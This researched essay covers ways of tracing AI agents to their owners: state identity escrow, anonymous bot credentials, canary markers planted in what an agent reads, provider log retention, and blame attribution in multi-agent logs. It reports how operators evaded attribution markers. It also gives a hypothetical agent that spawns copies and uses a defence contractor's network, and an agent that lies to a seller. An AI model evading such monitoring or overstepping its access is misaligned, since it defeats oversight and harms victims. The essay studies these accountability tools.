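China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and a national service for checking internet users' identities, knows who a person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, knows only the agents. The two bodies share a reference number for each person. Other services that use the ministry's identity check get a different number for the same person, so they can't match their records against the Center's.

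If Maria lived in China, she would register her agent like this:

1. She opens the Center's app, which redirects her to the ministry's service. The ministry checks her identity, partly by scanning her face.
2. The ministry sends the Center a reference number, say 58213, and confirms that it belongs to a real person. It doesn't send her name.
3. The Center issues Maria a digital identifier, which doesn't contain her name either. She installs the Center's connector software wherever her agent runs.
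4. The agent creates a private key and a public key. The Center records the public key and issues a credential, which states that a verified person is behind it.
5. China's internet registry, CNNIC, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

The two bodies now hold these records:

Ministry: 58213 → Maria's name

State Information Center: 58213 → Maria's digital identifier → the agent's public key → the agent's address

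The ministry checks Maria only once. If she adds another agent, she links it to her existing identifier without another face scan. For a company, the state register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

When the agent contacts a marketplace that requires accountability, the connector makes a new proof that the credential is valid. The marketplace learns the agent's address and that a verified person is behind it, but it sees neither 58213 nor Maria's digital identifier. It keeps the proof in case of a dispute. Services that don't need accountability can accept agents without a proof.

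If Tom complains, a legal authority takes the agent's address from the marketplace's records and orders the Center to hand over the matching reference number, 58213. It then orders the ministry to identify the person with that number. This lets the authority link the agent to its owner without either agency learning the link.

Tom may still have trouble proving the lie. The stored proof shows that Maria's agent contacted the marketplace, but not necessarily what it wrote. The agent's key can also sign individual messages, but according to the paper, whether the system will do this won't be confirmed until a later version. If Maria's agent creates helpers that share its connector, they also share its key, so no one can tell from the trace which of them acted.

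Splitting the link has advantages over a single database with strict access rules. The Center's records cover agents and the ministry's contain names, so a thief who copies only one set can't match agents to names. The marketplace has no names to leak, sell or hand over to a court. An improper trace would also need orders to two agencies, each of which may keep a record.

But the agent's address is the same everywhere, so services that pool their records can follow one agent from site to site. If it books a single household's dental appointments and school trips, they can work out whose it is without the ministry's help. The Center can also see that several agents share the reference 58213 and combine their activity into one profile, which a single order to the ministry would connect to Maria. Giving each agent a separate reference would prevent this, but the paper points out that tracing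 a person's agents or revoking their credentials would then be harder.

### What is running in China

The July 2026 version of the paper describes the system as built and under internal testing, with a public launch planned for the third quarter. Nobody seems to have reported a launch since. The paper contains no operating data, so its privacy claims rest on the design.

It does commit to later publishing some results, as far as government rules allow, including how much misuse occurred and how often the authorities traced an agent's owner. It also commits not to treat a low number of traces as success, because that could just mean few people were using the system. These are good commitments, but the people making them are not independent. Yifan He, the lead author, runs a company that helped build the system and has a commercial interest in the joint venture that operates it. The other authors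 work for state bodies involved in it.

Other Chinese schemes for identifying agents have made more visible progress. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on a national framework, GB/Z 185-2026, meant to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents. Officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes under the framework by late July, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (每经网, 2026), a Chinese business news report. Each code is supposed to be unique and traceable.

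The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has a network for registering agents and checking their identities. The network began trial operation and opened to outside applicants in the autumn, 证券时报 reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. It is separate from split-knowledge binding, so it shows that China is issuing identifiers to agents, but not that dividing the link between an agent and its owner among several agencies works in practice.

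### Vouching for a bot without naming it

A pseudonym hides Maria's name but still lets a site recognise her agent and block it. Rescorla and Barnes worry that some sites would abuse this power. A government site could block bots that track law enforcement, a housing or job site those that check for discrimination, and a shop those that compare prices. People would also no longer be able to collect web pages anonymously with automated tools. Web Bot Auth makes such blocking easier because each operator signs its requests.

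Their alternative uses *anonymous credentials*, which prove that the holder belongs to an approved group without showing which member it is. In Anonymous Bot Authentication, a site learns that an approved body vouches for the agent, but not which agent it is or who runs it.

The approved body is called an anchor. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that each anchor could publish its own conditions for applicants, such as being a registered company, controlling a web address or paying $100. At registration, the anchor learns who is applying and checks that they qualify. It then gives the agent a signed endorsement, which works at any number of sites.

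The agent doesn't show this endorsement to the marketplace, since that would make it recognisable. It uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof tells the marketplace that a particular anchor has endorsed the agent and that the agent hasn't already used this endorsement there in the current period. The marketplace then issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests, say 1,000. (A separate organisation can do this on the marketplace's behalf.)

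The marketplace has to catch an agent that asks for a second credential too soon, even though it can't recognise the agent. It does so with a number called a nullifier. In simplified form,

nullifier = F(secret, site, period)

where the secret comes from the agent's endorsement. If the agent applies twice to the same site in one period, the proofs look different but the nullifier is the same, so the marketplace notices the repeat. A different site gets a different nullifier, so two sites can't use it to match their visitors. The protocol on which the current draft builds doesn't appear to include the site in this calculation yet, and Rescorla and Barnes have flagged this as a problem to fix.

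From then on, the agent presents its credential with each request. The marketplace can enforce the limit but can't tell which requests came from the same agent. It must also give the same limit to everyone the anchor endorses, because it can't single anyone out.

If an agent causes harm, the marketplace can report only that it belonged to one of the anchor's customers. The anchor has a list of those customers but doesn't know which one contacted the marketplace. Even if the marketplace acts as its own anchor, the proof prevents it from linking a registration to a later visit. Tom can't identify Maria from the credential, though he could still look for other evidence, such as an internet address.

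Rescorla and Barnes say that their system doesn't support auditing a bot's behaviour or keeping lists of individual bots to admit or block. A site can still cut off a bot that has used up its limit, or refuse everyone endorsed by a particular anchor. They say they left these features out deliberately, because any method that let a housing site block one abusive bot would also let it block a bot checking for discrimination. They also acknowledge that anonymity makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect, especially if anchors have low standards.

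The anonymity set is everyone the same anchor endorses, so an anchor that endorses only non-profit groups that monitor housing would hide them poorly. Rescorla and Barnes therefore favour a small number of anchors or policies. An anchor could also secretly use a different key for each customer, which would make every customer recognisable, though public checks on the anchor's keys might expose this.

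The proposal is at an early stage. According to the July draft, it hasn't had significant security analysis. The draft will expire on 20 January 2027 unless someone updates it.

| | Workshop proposal | Split-knowledge binding | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned at registration | The registry learns the principal and the agent | The ministry learns the person; the State Information Center learns the agent | The anchor learns who is applying |
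| Learned by the site in ordinary use | That the agent has a PPID, plus any profile details it may see | The agent's address, and that a verified person is behind it | Which anchor endorsed the agent |
| Learned after harm | Whoever succeeds through due process learns the principal | A legal authority that compels both agencies learns the person | Nobody learns the owner through the system |
| Can a site block one agent? | Probably, by its PPID | Yes, by its address | No, except by enforcing a usage limit |
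| Status in late 2026 | Proposal | Built, according to its developers, with no operating data published | Early draft |

### The trouble with having somebody who can look

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that if nobody can ever trace an agent to its principal, the system provides immunity instead of accountability. That seems right for sales and payments, but less convincing for a bot that reads public pages, because the worst harm may be an overloaded server and a usage limit may be enough. The paper limits its argument to actions with legal consequences.

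But if an organization can trace the agent, Maria depends on it to keep out thieves, refuse bribes and resist political pressure. Security researchers have made a similar case against giving governments special access to encrypted data since the 1990s. The paper takes up three of their objections. The first is that special access creates a valuable target for attackers, and the paper replies that neither agency has anything worth stealing on its own. The second is that special access adds complexity. The paper claims a partial answer, since dividing records between two agencies needs no new cryptography. The third is that special access sets a precedent other governments can follow, and the paper concedes that it has no technical answer to this.

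Court orders are the most familiar safeguard. In the Chinese system, the agencies may disclose their halves only in response to a valid legal order, but no software enforces this rule. If an official accepts an improper order, the trace goes ahead. The system doesn't notify Maria, so she may have no chance to object. A government that introduces tracing for serious crime may also later change the law to allow it for minor offences or routine surveillance, using the same two databases.

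Divided custody protects better against one bad official than against a government. Both Chinese agencies belong to the same state, which can lawfully compel both. The protection may be even weaker in a police investigation, because law-enforcement bodies can request a trace and the police belong to the ministry that holds the names. Once investigators had the reference number from the Center, they might only need to ask their own ministry for the name.

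Cryptography could make the division stronger. In a threshold scheme, a name stays encrypted until enough key holders cooperate, even if a court or minister orders its release. The paper acknowledges that this would prevent abuse better than its own system, but does not use it because the ministry's identity service would need rebuilding and the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. The second reason is fair, and it applies equally to encrypted-message tracing schemes that divide trust among several organisations. In a threshold scheme, a lost key or an absent key holder can also block a legitimate trace.

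Keeping records of each trace ought to discourage abuse, but here it conflicts with privacy. For example, an inspector might want to know whether officials have been tracing protesters' agents. The Center's log shows which agents' reference numbers it disclosed, and the ministry's log shows which numbers it matched to names. An inspector who can compare the two logs can also identify the owners. The paper therefore withdraws any claim that the whole process is auditable. It suggests three safeguards that are not part of the system it describes: an independent oversight body with real powers, regular reviews after which tracing powers would lapse unless renewed, and published statistics on traces.

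The Center could also revoke the credentials linked to 58213 without revealing Maria's name, cutting off all her agents from every service that requires those credentials. It may do this only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but the paper doesn't specify which agencies qualify or how Maria could appeal. For someone who runs a business through agents, being cut off could do more damage than losing their anonymity.

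The paper describes the case against its own system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". It replies that registration is voluntary under current Chinese law, that companies can't see owners' names and that neither agency can identify anyone by itself. Registration will become less voluntary as more services demand a credential. Also, anyone who fails the facial recognition check can't register an agent, and facial recognition works worse for some groups of people than for others.

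### Companies or the state?

Whether escrow makes sense depends largely on whom Maria has more reason to fear. If she mainly wants to stop shops and data brokers from building a profile of her, escrow helps because those companies never receive her name. If she is an activist who fears the government, escrow gives the government the power she is worried about. In that case, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* favours leaving the credentials with the user, as the European Union's digital identity wallet does, so that Maria decides what to reveal each time.

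User control has a drawback for Tom, since Maria could decide to reveal nothing. It may also protect her less than it seems to. According to the paper, in the wallet's current design the issuer's signature on a credential looks the same every time the user presents it. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognise its own signature and work out where she had been. The technology doesn't prevent this kind of tracking, although EU law prohibits it without the user's permission.

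Whatever the comparison shows, the paper argues that nobody should deploy escrow where courts can't effectively restrain the body that does the tracing. It leaves the question of whether China meets this condition to legal experts. That omission is hard to overlook, because the case for the system depends on the answer.

### What the victim can do

Under split-knowledge binding, Tom can't find out by himself who cheated him. He has to persuade a legal authority to start a trace, and the police may not think a €400 camera is worth two formal orders. The paper accepts this drawback because any method that let victims identify owners directly could also be used by the companies the scheme is meant to keep out. The workshop's registry might be quicker, depending on what qualified as due process. Anonymous Bot Authentication gives him only the name of the anchor.

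The trace may also end at a straw principal, who lent their name or had it stolen. Finding the person responsible would then take ordinary detective work. The Chinese system includes precautions against linking an agent to the wrong person, but according to the paper, these may fail if somebody has taken over that person's device.

Tom would face another obstacle if the owner had registered in another country, because no countries have yet agreed to recognize each other's agent identities. The paper argues that a country with strong courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet the first country's legal standards. It predicts that trade between agents will therefore split between countries with strong courts and those without. Sellers like Tom might then prefer to deal with agents whose owners they could pursue in their own courts.

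## Can an agent be traced through its provider's records?

Tom may not need a registry to find Maria. The company that runs the model behind her agent probably has a record of the whole conversation, even if the marketplace encrypts its chats end to end.

Suppose Tom asks, "Have you paid?" His phone encrypts the question, and the marketplace delivers it but can't read it. The agent's software then decrypts the question and sends the text to the provider, whose model needs it to answer. The model's reply, "I have paid the €400," is also readable on the provider's servers before the agent's software encrypts it for Tom. Knodel and colleagues point out that end-to-end encryption doesn't stop a sender's or recipient's device from passing readable copies to an AI service, although doing so routinely would undermine the point of encrypting. Tom never agreed to share his messages with Maria's provider,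 and he may not know it exists.

The provider handles both sides of the conversation and knows which account the session belongs to, which makes it both useful to an investigator and a risk to privacy. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's records of its own agents helped the investigation. But a provider with millions of customers still has to work out which session to look at.

### Putting a marker in what the agent reads

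Chocron and colleagues explain why the usual clues don't lead to the provider's records. An internet address generally points to a hosting company, and the agent's marketplace account may be disposable. Software can sometimes recognise an agent by its timing and vocabulary, but not identify its owner. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's writing, shows at best which model wrote a message, and many customers may share that model. A court could order a provider to open its records, but someone would first have to identify the provider and the approximate session.

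Their method looks at what the agent reads instead of what it writes. An authorised party puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, into something the agent will pass to its model, and the provider searches its logs for that marker. In Tom's case it might work like this:

1. An investigator uses Tom's chat to ask the agent about "case 7Q-4417-XD", a number that exists nowhere else.
2. The investigator notes that the message arrived at 14:30 and allows a minute on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
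3. The investigator sends the case number and the time window to every provider that takes part in the scheme, since any of them might be running the agent.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. The search runs on the provider's own systems, so the investigator doesn't see anyone else's conversations.
5. The provider with a match finds the account behind the session. It can warn the customer, slow or suspend the account, or pass the result on for an investigation or legal proceedings.

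Any long piece of text the agent received can take the place of an invented number, as long as it appears in only one session during the window. If Tom had told the agent about a seahorse-shaped scratch on the lens cap, the provider could search for that sentence even after the agent had stopped replying.

Agents that don't accept messages are harder to reach. The investigator has to guess which page or file the agent will open next, put a marker there, and record when something reads it. Chocron and colleagues say that a wrong guess would miss the agent but not lead to a false accusation. That is true if nobody reads the marker, but a marker on a public page could also turn up in the session of an unrelated agent that opened the page at the same moment.

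### Markers made of meaning

An exact string can be lost by accident. A voice agent may mishear the case number, and an agent in a long conversation may keep only a summary. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's angry mood, a way of framing a topic, or the layout of a web page.

Many ordinary conversations involve an angry caller, so one such feature identifies nobody. The method relies on combinations. The investigator starts with a list of candidate features, secretly picks a set K of them at random, and works them into what the agent reads. The provider then uses a trained classifier to estimate which features are present in each session. If P is the set it finds in a session, the session matches when

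|P ∩ K| ≥ m

which means that at least m of the chosen features are there. In the main test on conversations, the list had 30 features, the investigator chose five and the provider looked for at least three. There are 142,506 ways to choose five features from 30.

A simplified calculation shows why the combination helps. Suppose each feature appears in one ordinary conversation in ten, independently of the others. The chance that an innocent conversation contains at least three of the five is

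10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

Real features aren't independent, since angry people may also write short sentences, so Chocron and colleagues measured the rate instead of calculating it.

### How well did it work?

They tried the method in three settings. For the first, a small AI model wrote 200,000 conversations between a person and an agent, covering 41 everyday scenarios. For the second, they imitated an agent that collects information from websites by putting markers into 10,000 real web pages and comparing these with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For the third, they built a hacking agent and gave it 15 puzzles that required breaking into a practice website and finding a hidden code.

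When nobody interfered with exact markers, the search recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random code in the hacking puzzles. On web pages, the software that prepares a page for a model sometimes removed a marker, but the best-placed visible markers got through more than 60% of the time, even when another AI model had extracted the text. The search takes little compute, and in tests on up to 13,000 sessions, its running time grew in proportion to the number of sessions.

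Markers based on meaning were less precise. The table gives the results with five features. The two right-hand columns come from tests in which the agent's operator tried to avoid attribution, first without knowing the list of candidate features and then knowing it.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Innocent sessions wrongly matched | Found despite uninformed evasion | Found despite informed evasion |
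|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Hacking puzzles | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

With 2,000 sessions in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 30 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. Chocron and colleagues have in mind providers with millions of sessions running at once, and a million sessions would produce 15,000 innocent matches. A stricter setting, which required six of nine features to be present, cut the rate to 0.2% but found only 79% of the marked conversations. It would still produce 2,000 innocent matches in a million sessions. The paper fairly describes the output as a ranked list for staff to review. Markers made of meaning mostly narrow the provider's search, whereas an exact marker lets it identify a session.

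According to the paper's abstract, an operator can't suppress the strongest markers without damaging the agent's own work. The results support this well for web pages but poorly for conversations, where informed evasion reduced recovery to 19.2% of marked sessions. With nine features instead of five, recovery in conversations fell only from 100% to 84.7%, and the agent lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages it received. In the hacking puzzles, evasion reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. These runs used different numbers of features from those in the table, so nobody knows how much the agent's work suffered when recovery fell to 19.2%. A third form of evasion prevented every match, but the agent lost between 43% and 84% of its ordinary traffic.

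The results have other limitations. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have given the classifier more text to analyze. The false-match rate for the hacking puzzles comes from only 150 sessions, so a single error moves it by two-thirds of a percentage point. Chocron and colleagues also didn't search any real provider's logs.

Tom's case is one of the easier ones. If Maria only wanted a camera, the chat goes directly to the model, so an exact marker would probably be enough.

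### Who may ask for a search?

Anyone who could place a marker and get an answer from the provider could identify an agent's owner. A shop could learn who was comparing its prices, and an official could learn whose agents were reading an opposition newspaper. Chocron and colleagues restrict requests for this reason. They add that a provider should review a match through its abuse team or a legal process before acting on it. The matching threshold should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so warning a customer needs less certainty than giving a name to the police.

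These rules depend on people following them, and the search would work just as well if they didn't. The provider is in much the same position as the holder of an identity in escrow, except that it also has the conversations. The search also affects people who have nothing to do with the complaint. Software examines every session in the window, and if 30 match by chance, the provider's staff may read 30 innocent conversations while looking for the one that contains the lie.

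A correct match can still point to a victim. Chocron and colleagues note that when a stranger hijacks an agent, the records lead to the account of the agent's owner. The same is true of stolen logins, which Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions as a kind of misuse the company has seen.

### How long do the records last?

A provider can search only the records it has kept. To monitor how its models are used, OpenAI logs the requests that other companies' software sends them, and by default it keeps these logs for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI can keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement called zero data retention. Some services aren't eligible, including OpenAI's developer interface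 for agents, which stores an agent's working data until the customer deletes it.

Anthropic has stricter retention rules for its strongest models. According to its *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The list of covered models began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and now includes Fable 5.2. Customers who can't accept this may use older models, and for a limited time some can use the Fable models without retention in their own internal applications. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, kept prompts for up to 30 days as of February 2025, according to a company moderator in Singh (2025), *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

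The companies keep these records to detect misuse, not to help people like Tom. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Neither question looks alarming alone. Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that it considered its 30-day rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, though it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow.

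Thirty days may be enough for Tom if he complains as soon as he notices the money is missing. If he waits for the bank, then the marketplace, then the police, the record may be gone before anyone asks for it. Keeping records longer would help him, but it would also leave more of everyone's conversations for a thief to steal or a court to demand.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court made such a demand in a case unrelated to agents or tracing. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. Its lawyers wanted to examine ChatGPT's responses to users and worried that OpenAI was deleting the evidence. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted.

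According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as business customers without a zero-retention agreement. It included chats users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes from its systems within 30 days. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with zero retention, whose data OpenAI had never stored.

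OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy promises. The court replied that it was too early to weigh such burdens. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can become important evidence once a lawsuit has begun.

The two sides later agreed to end the broad duty from 26 September 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025 and only a small legal and security team can access it.

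The newspapers also first asked for 120 million chats. OpenAI offered 20 million, then fought the request for those as well, arguing that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered the company to produce the 20 million within seven days, after removing identifying details, which she considered enough to protect users (The Decoder, *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in January 2026 (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

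CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports that in July the newspapers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, which the company denies. The main question, whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, remains open. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September to decide it without a trial.

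The users whose chats the newspapers received weren't parties to the lawsuit, and most of them had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper. A provider that promises to use its logs only against abuse can't guarantee that a court will respect that limit. Removing names protected the users to some extent in this case because the newspapers cared about the text, not who had typed it, but a court that wanted to know who was behind an agent would need the names.

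### What European law will require

In the cases above, the providers chose how long to keep their logs until a court intervened. The EU's AI Act will set a minimum period for "high-risk" AI systems. Articles 12 and 19 require these systems to record events automatically while they operate, and require their developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use these systems.

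These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into other products, such as medical devices and machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

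These rules would probably require an agent that rejects job applicants to keep logs, but not one that buys used cameras, so they are unlikely to help Tom. A record of events also needn't contain the full text of every message, so the duty is much narrower than the one in the Russian law at issue in *Podchasov*.

### Services that can't read what they process

Some companies are instead designing their AI services to keep fewer records. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI features in WhatsApp, are designed to process requests on servers whose contents company staff can't read, and to delete the data after responding. This restores much of the confidentiality that a conversation loses when an AI service joins it, but it also leaves no log to search if someone complains later.

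OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to keep some ability to detect misuse while giving up access to the text of customers' prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The prompts and responses stay on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer has. Software looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff don't see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal a suspension or help an investigation. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

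Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records in the customer's own cloud account. The software checks a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends warnings to the customer's own staff for review. Anthropic says banks and other regulated businesses asked for this because strict rules govern who may see their clients' information. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

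Both systems are for businesses, and neither is designed for answering victims' questions. A lie about €400 is unlikely to set off an alarm built to catch cyberattacks. If Maria's shopping service used one of these systems, the service would hold the record of her session instead of the provider. For Tom that may be no worse, since an honest company can look up its own customer. The arrangement works badly when the business itself is the wrongdoer, because it then holds the evidence and receives the warnings. OpenAI could still suspend the business's account in response to an alert, but it couldn't show anyone what the account had done.

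OpenAI's terms allow it to end zero retention for a particular customer and model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever its software flags as a likely violation. This lets OpenAI investigate future activity, but it can't recover conversations that were never stored.

### Models with no provider

Canary searches have a firmer limit, which Chocron and colleagues state plainly. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no outside company has a log. (An open-weight model that a company hosts for paying customers is still within reach, because that company can record the calls.)

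They argue that the gap matters less than expected because even skilled attackers have relied on hosted models. Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, its programming agent, in a spying campaign against roughly 30 targets. In another case, one person reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But these attacks became known partly because they left traces with a provider. Attacks that use private models are much less likely to come to light this way, so we can't infer from these examples how common they are.

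Private models can also do demanding work, such as Hugging Face's analysis of the July intrusion. A hospital or a law firm might run its own model to keep confidential records away from outside companies. If an agent running on a private model had lied to Tom, he would have to rely on whatever the marketplace knew about its account.

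## When several agents take part, which one is responsible?

Maria's provider might find the session in which an agent lied to Tom and discover that several agents had worked in it. Perhaps the shopping agent started copies of itself to compare cameras, gave the listings to a smaller model to read, and left the payment to another company's agent. The provider would know which account they all worked for, but not necessarily how many agents there were or which one was responsible for the lie.

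### Counting agents

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant, a future version of Claude, starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and brings in a group of small open-weight models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist. One log entry shows that an agent calling itself a particular build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running that agent.

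Copies of an agent might count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as many, since each had its own task and memory. Agents built on different companies' models can work so closely together that they behave like one. A long-running agent can have its model, instructions and memory replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. Some instances last seconds and others years. People can copy only the model, or its instructions and conversation as well, so two copies may resemble the original in different ways. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its internal workings, so an observer has to infer them from its behaviour. Links between parent and descendant instances would show which agent created which, but not whether to treat them as one.

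"Thin" identity links an action to a human principal. If every copy worked for Maria, it links their actions to her, however many copies there were. Arbel and colleagues think that to penalise the AI itself, the law will also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals.

They compare an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. The law can punish Walmart if a manager ordered the crime or could easily have prevented it, but it also punishes the employee, who was best placed to prevent the murder. A careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, since the point of using one is not having to. Penalizing only owners would therefore fail to deter some harm.

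A penalty has to fall on the right AI. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, the law gives her no reason to behave. If the twins care only about achieving a shared goal, no matter which of them does it, punishing either one alone won't work, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

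Penalizing AI agents assumes that they respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues say that agents needn't be conscious or afraid, as long as penalties change what they do. An agent that manages money for years could plausibly respond this way, but one that exists for ten minutes to buy a camera has little to lose. That is one reason to attach penalties to something that lasts longer than the agent.

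### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The owner would give a managing AI a private key, and the manager could issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, it could let one agent spend up to $100 and another only read. A public registry would let the marketplace check these permissions. The marketplace wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, but an investigator could get it through legal process.

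Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act. The A-corp couldn't blame a rogue sub-agent, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. Tom could sue the A-corp without working out which of several agents had lied to him.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from this arrangement. An A-corp needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so its managing AIs would share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The authors base this prediction on how ordinary companies behave, and there are no working A-corps to test it on.

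The most common objection to making an AI a legal person is that its owners could use it to avoid paying for harm, which critics also call "responsibility laundering". Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability by default, so if Tom won €400 from an A-corp that had only €50, he might recover only the €50. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that an AI "person" could become a shield for the people who build and use it. Nobody can jail an AI, and it may own nothing beyond what its creators gave it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) mentions compulsory insurance as a possible safeguard, but expects such measures to require substantial changes to the law. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the same worry was one reason the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons" was rejected.

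Arbel and colleagues reply that owners could still lose everything they had put into an A-corp. Courts could also make them pay personally if they had underfunded it, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide fraud. Neither an owner who ordered the lie nor a developer who negligently built the agent would be protected. Existing law has gaps too. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that owners may already escape liability by arguing that they didn't control or foresee their AI's decisions, and that an AI whose guardian has disappeared leaves no one to hold responsible.

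The reply works better for large losses than for small ones, since Tom is unlikely to go to court over €400 to prove that an A-corp had too little money. But the registry would identify the owner with or without limited liability. Arbel and colleagues defend the limit partly as an incentive to register, and they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

### Finding the agent in the log

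Even if the law treats a group of agents as one, the company running them needs to know which agent to fix. If the agents belong to different companies, a court may also need to know which one was responsible. Researchers have been testing whether AI models can work this out from logs.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents take turns. The tasks are practical questions with known answers. Three experts labelled each log with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the "decisive error".

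An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Write Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one. The error that agent *i* made at step *t* is decisive if

Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several errors meet this test, the earliest one counts.

The researchers gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time. It found the exact step more often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. On the longest logs, of around 100 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero.

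The experts also found the work hard, spending 84 hours on the labels and feeling unsure about 15% to 30% of them. The automated methods did better at showing which agent failed most often across many logs. That helps an engineer trying to improve a system, but not someone like Tom, who has a complaint about one run.

Step accuracy has improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best step-level results on the benchmark so far. The table compares them with the best 2025 results when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

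| System and target | Random guess | Best in 2025 paper | Liao and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system, right agent | 12.0% | 53.4% | 74.1% |
| Hand-built system, right step | 4.2% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Automatically generated systems, right agent | 29.1% | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| Automatically generated systems, right step | 19.1% | 16.6% | 50.0% |

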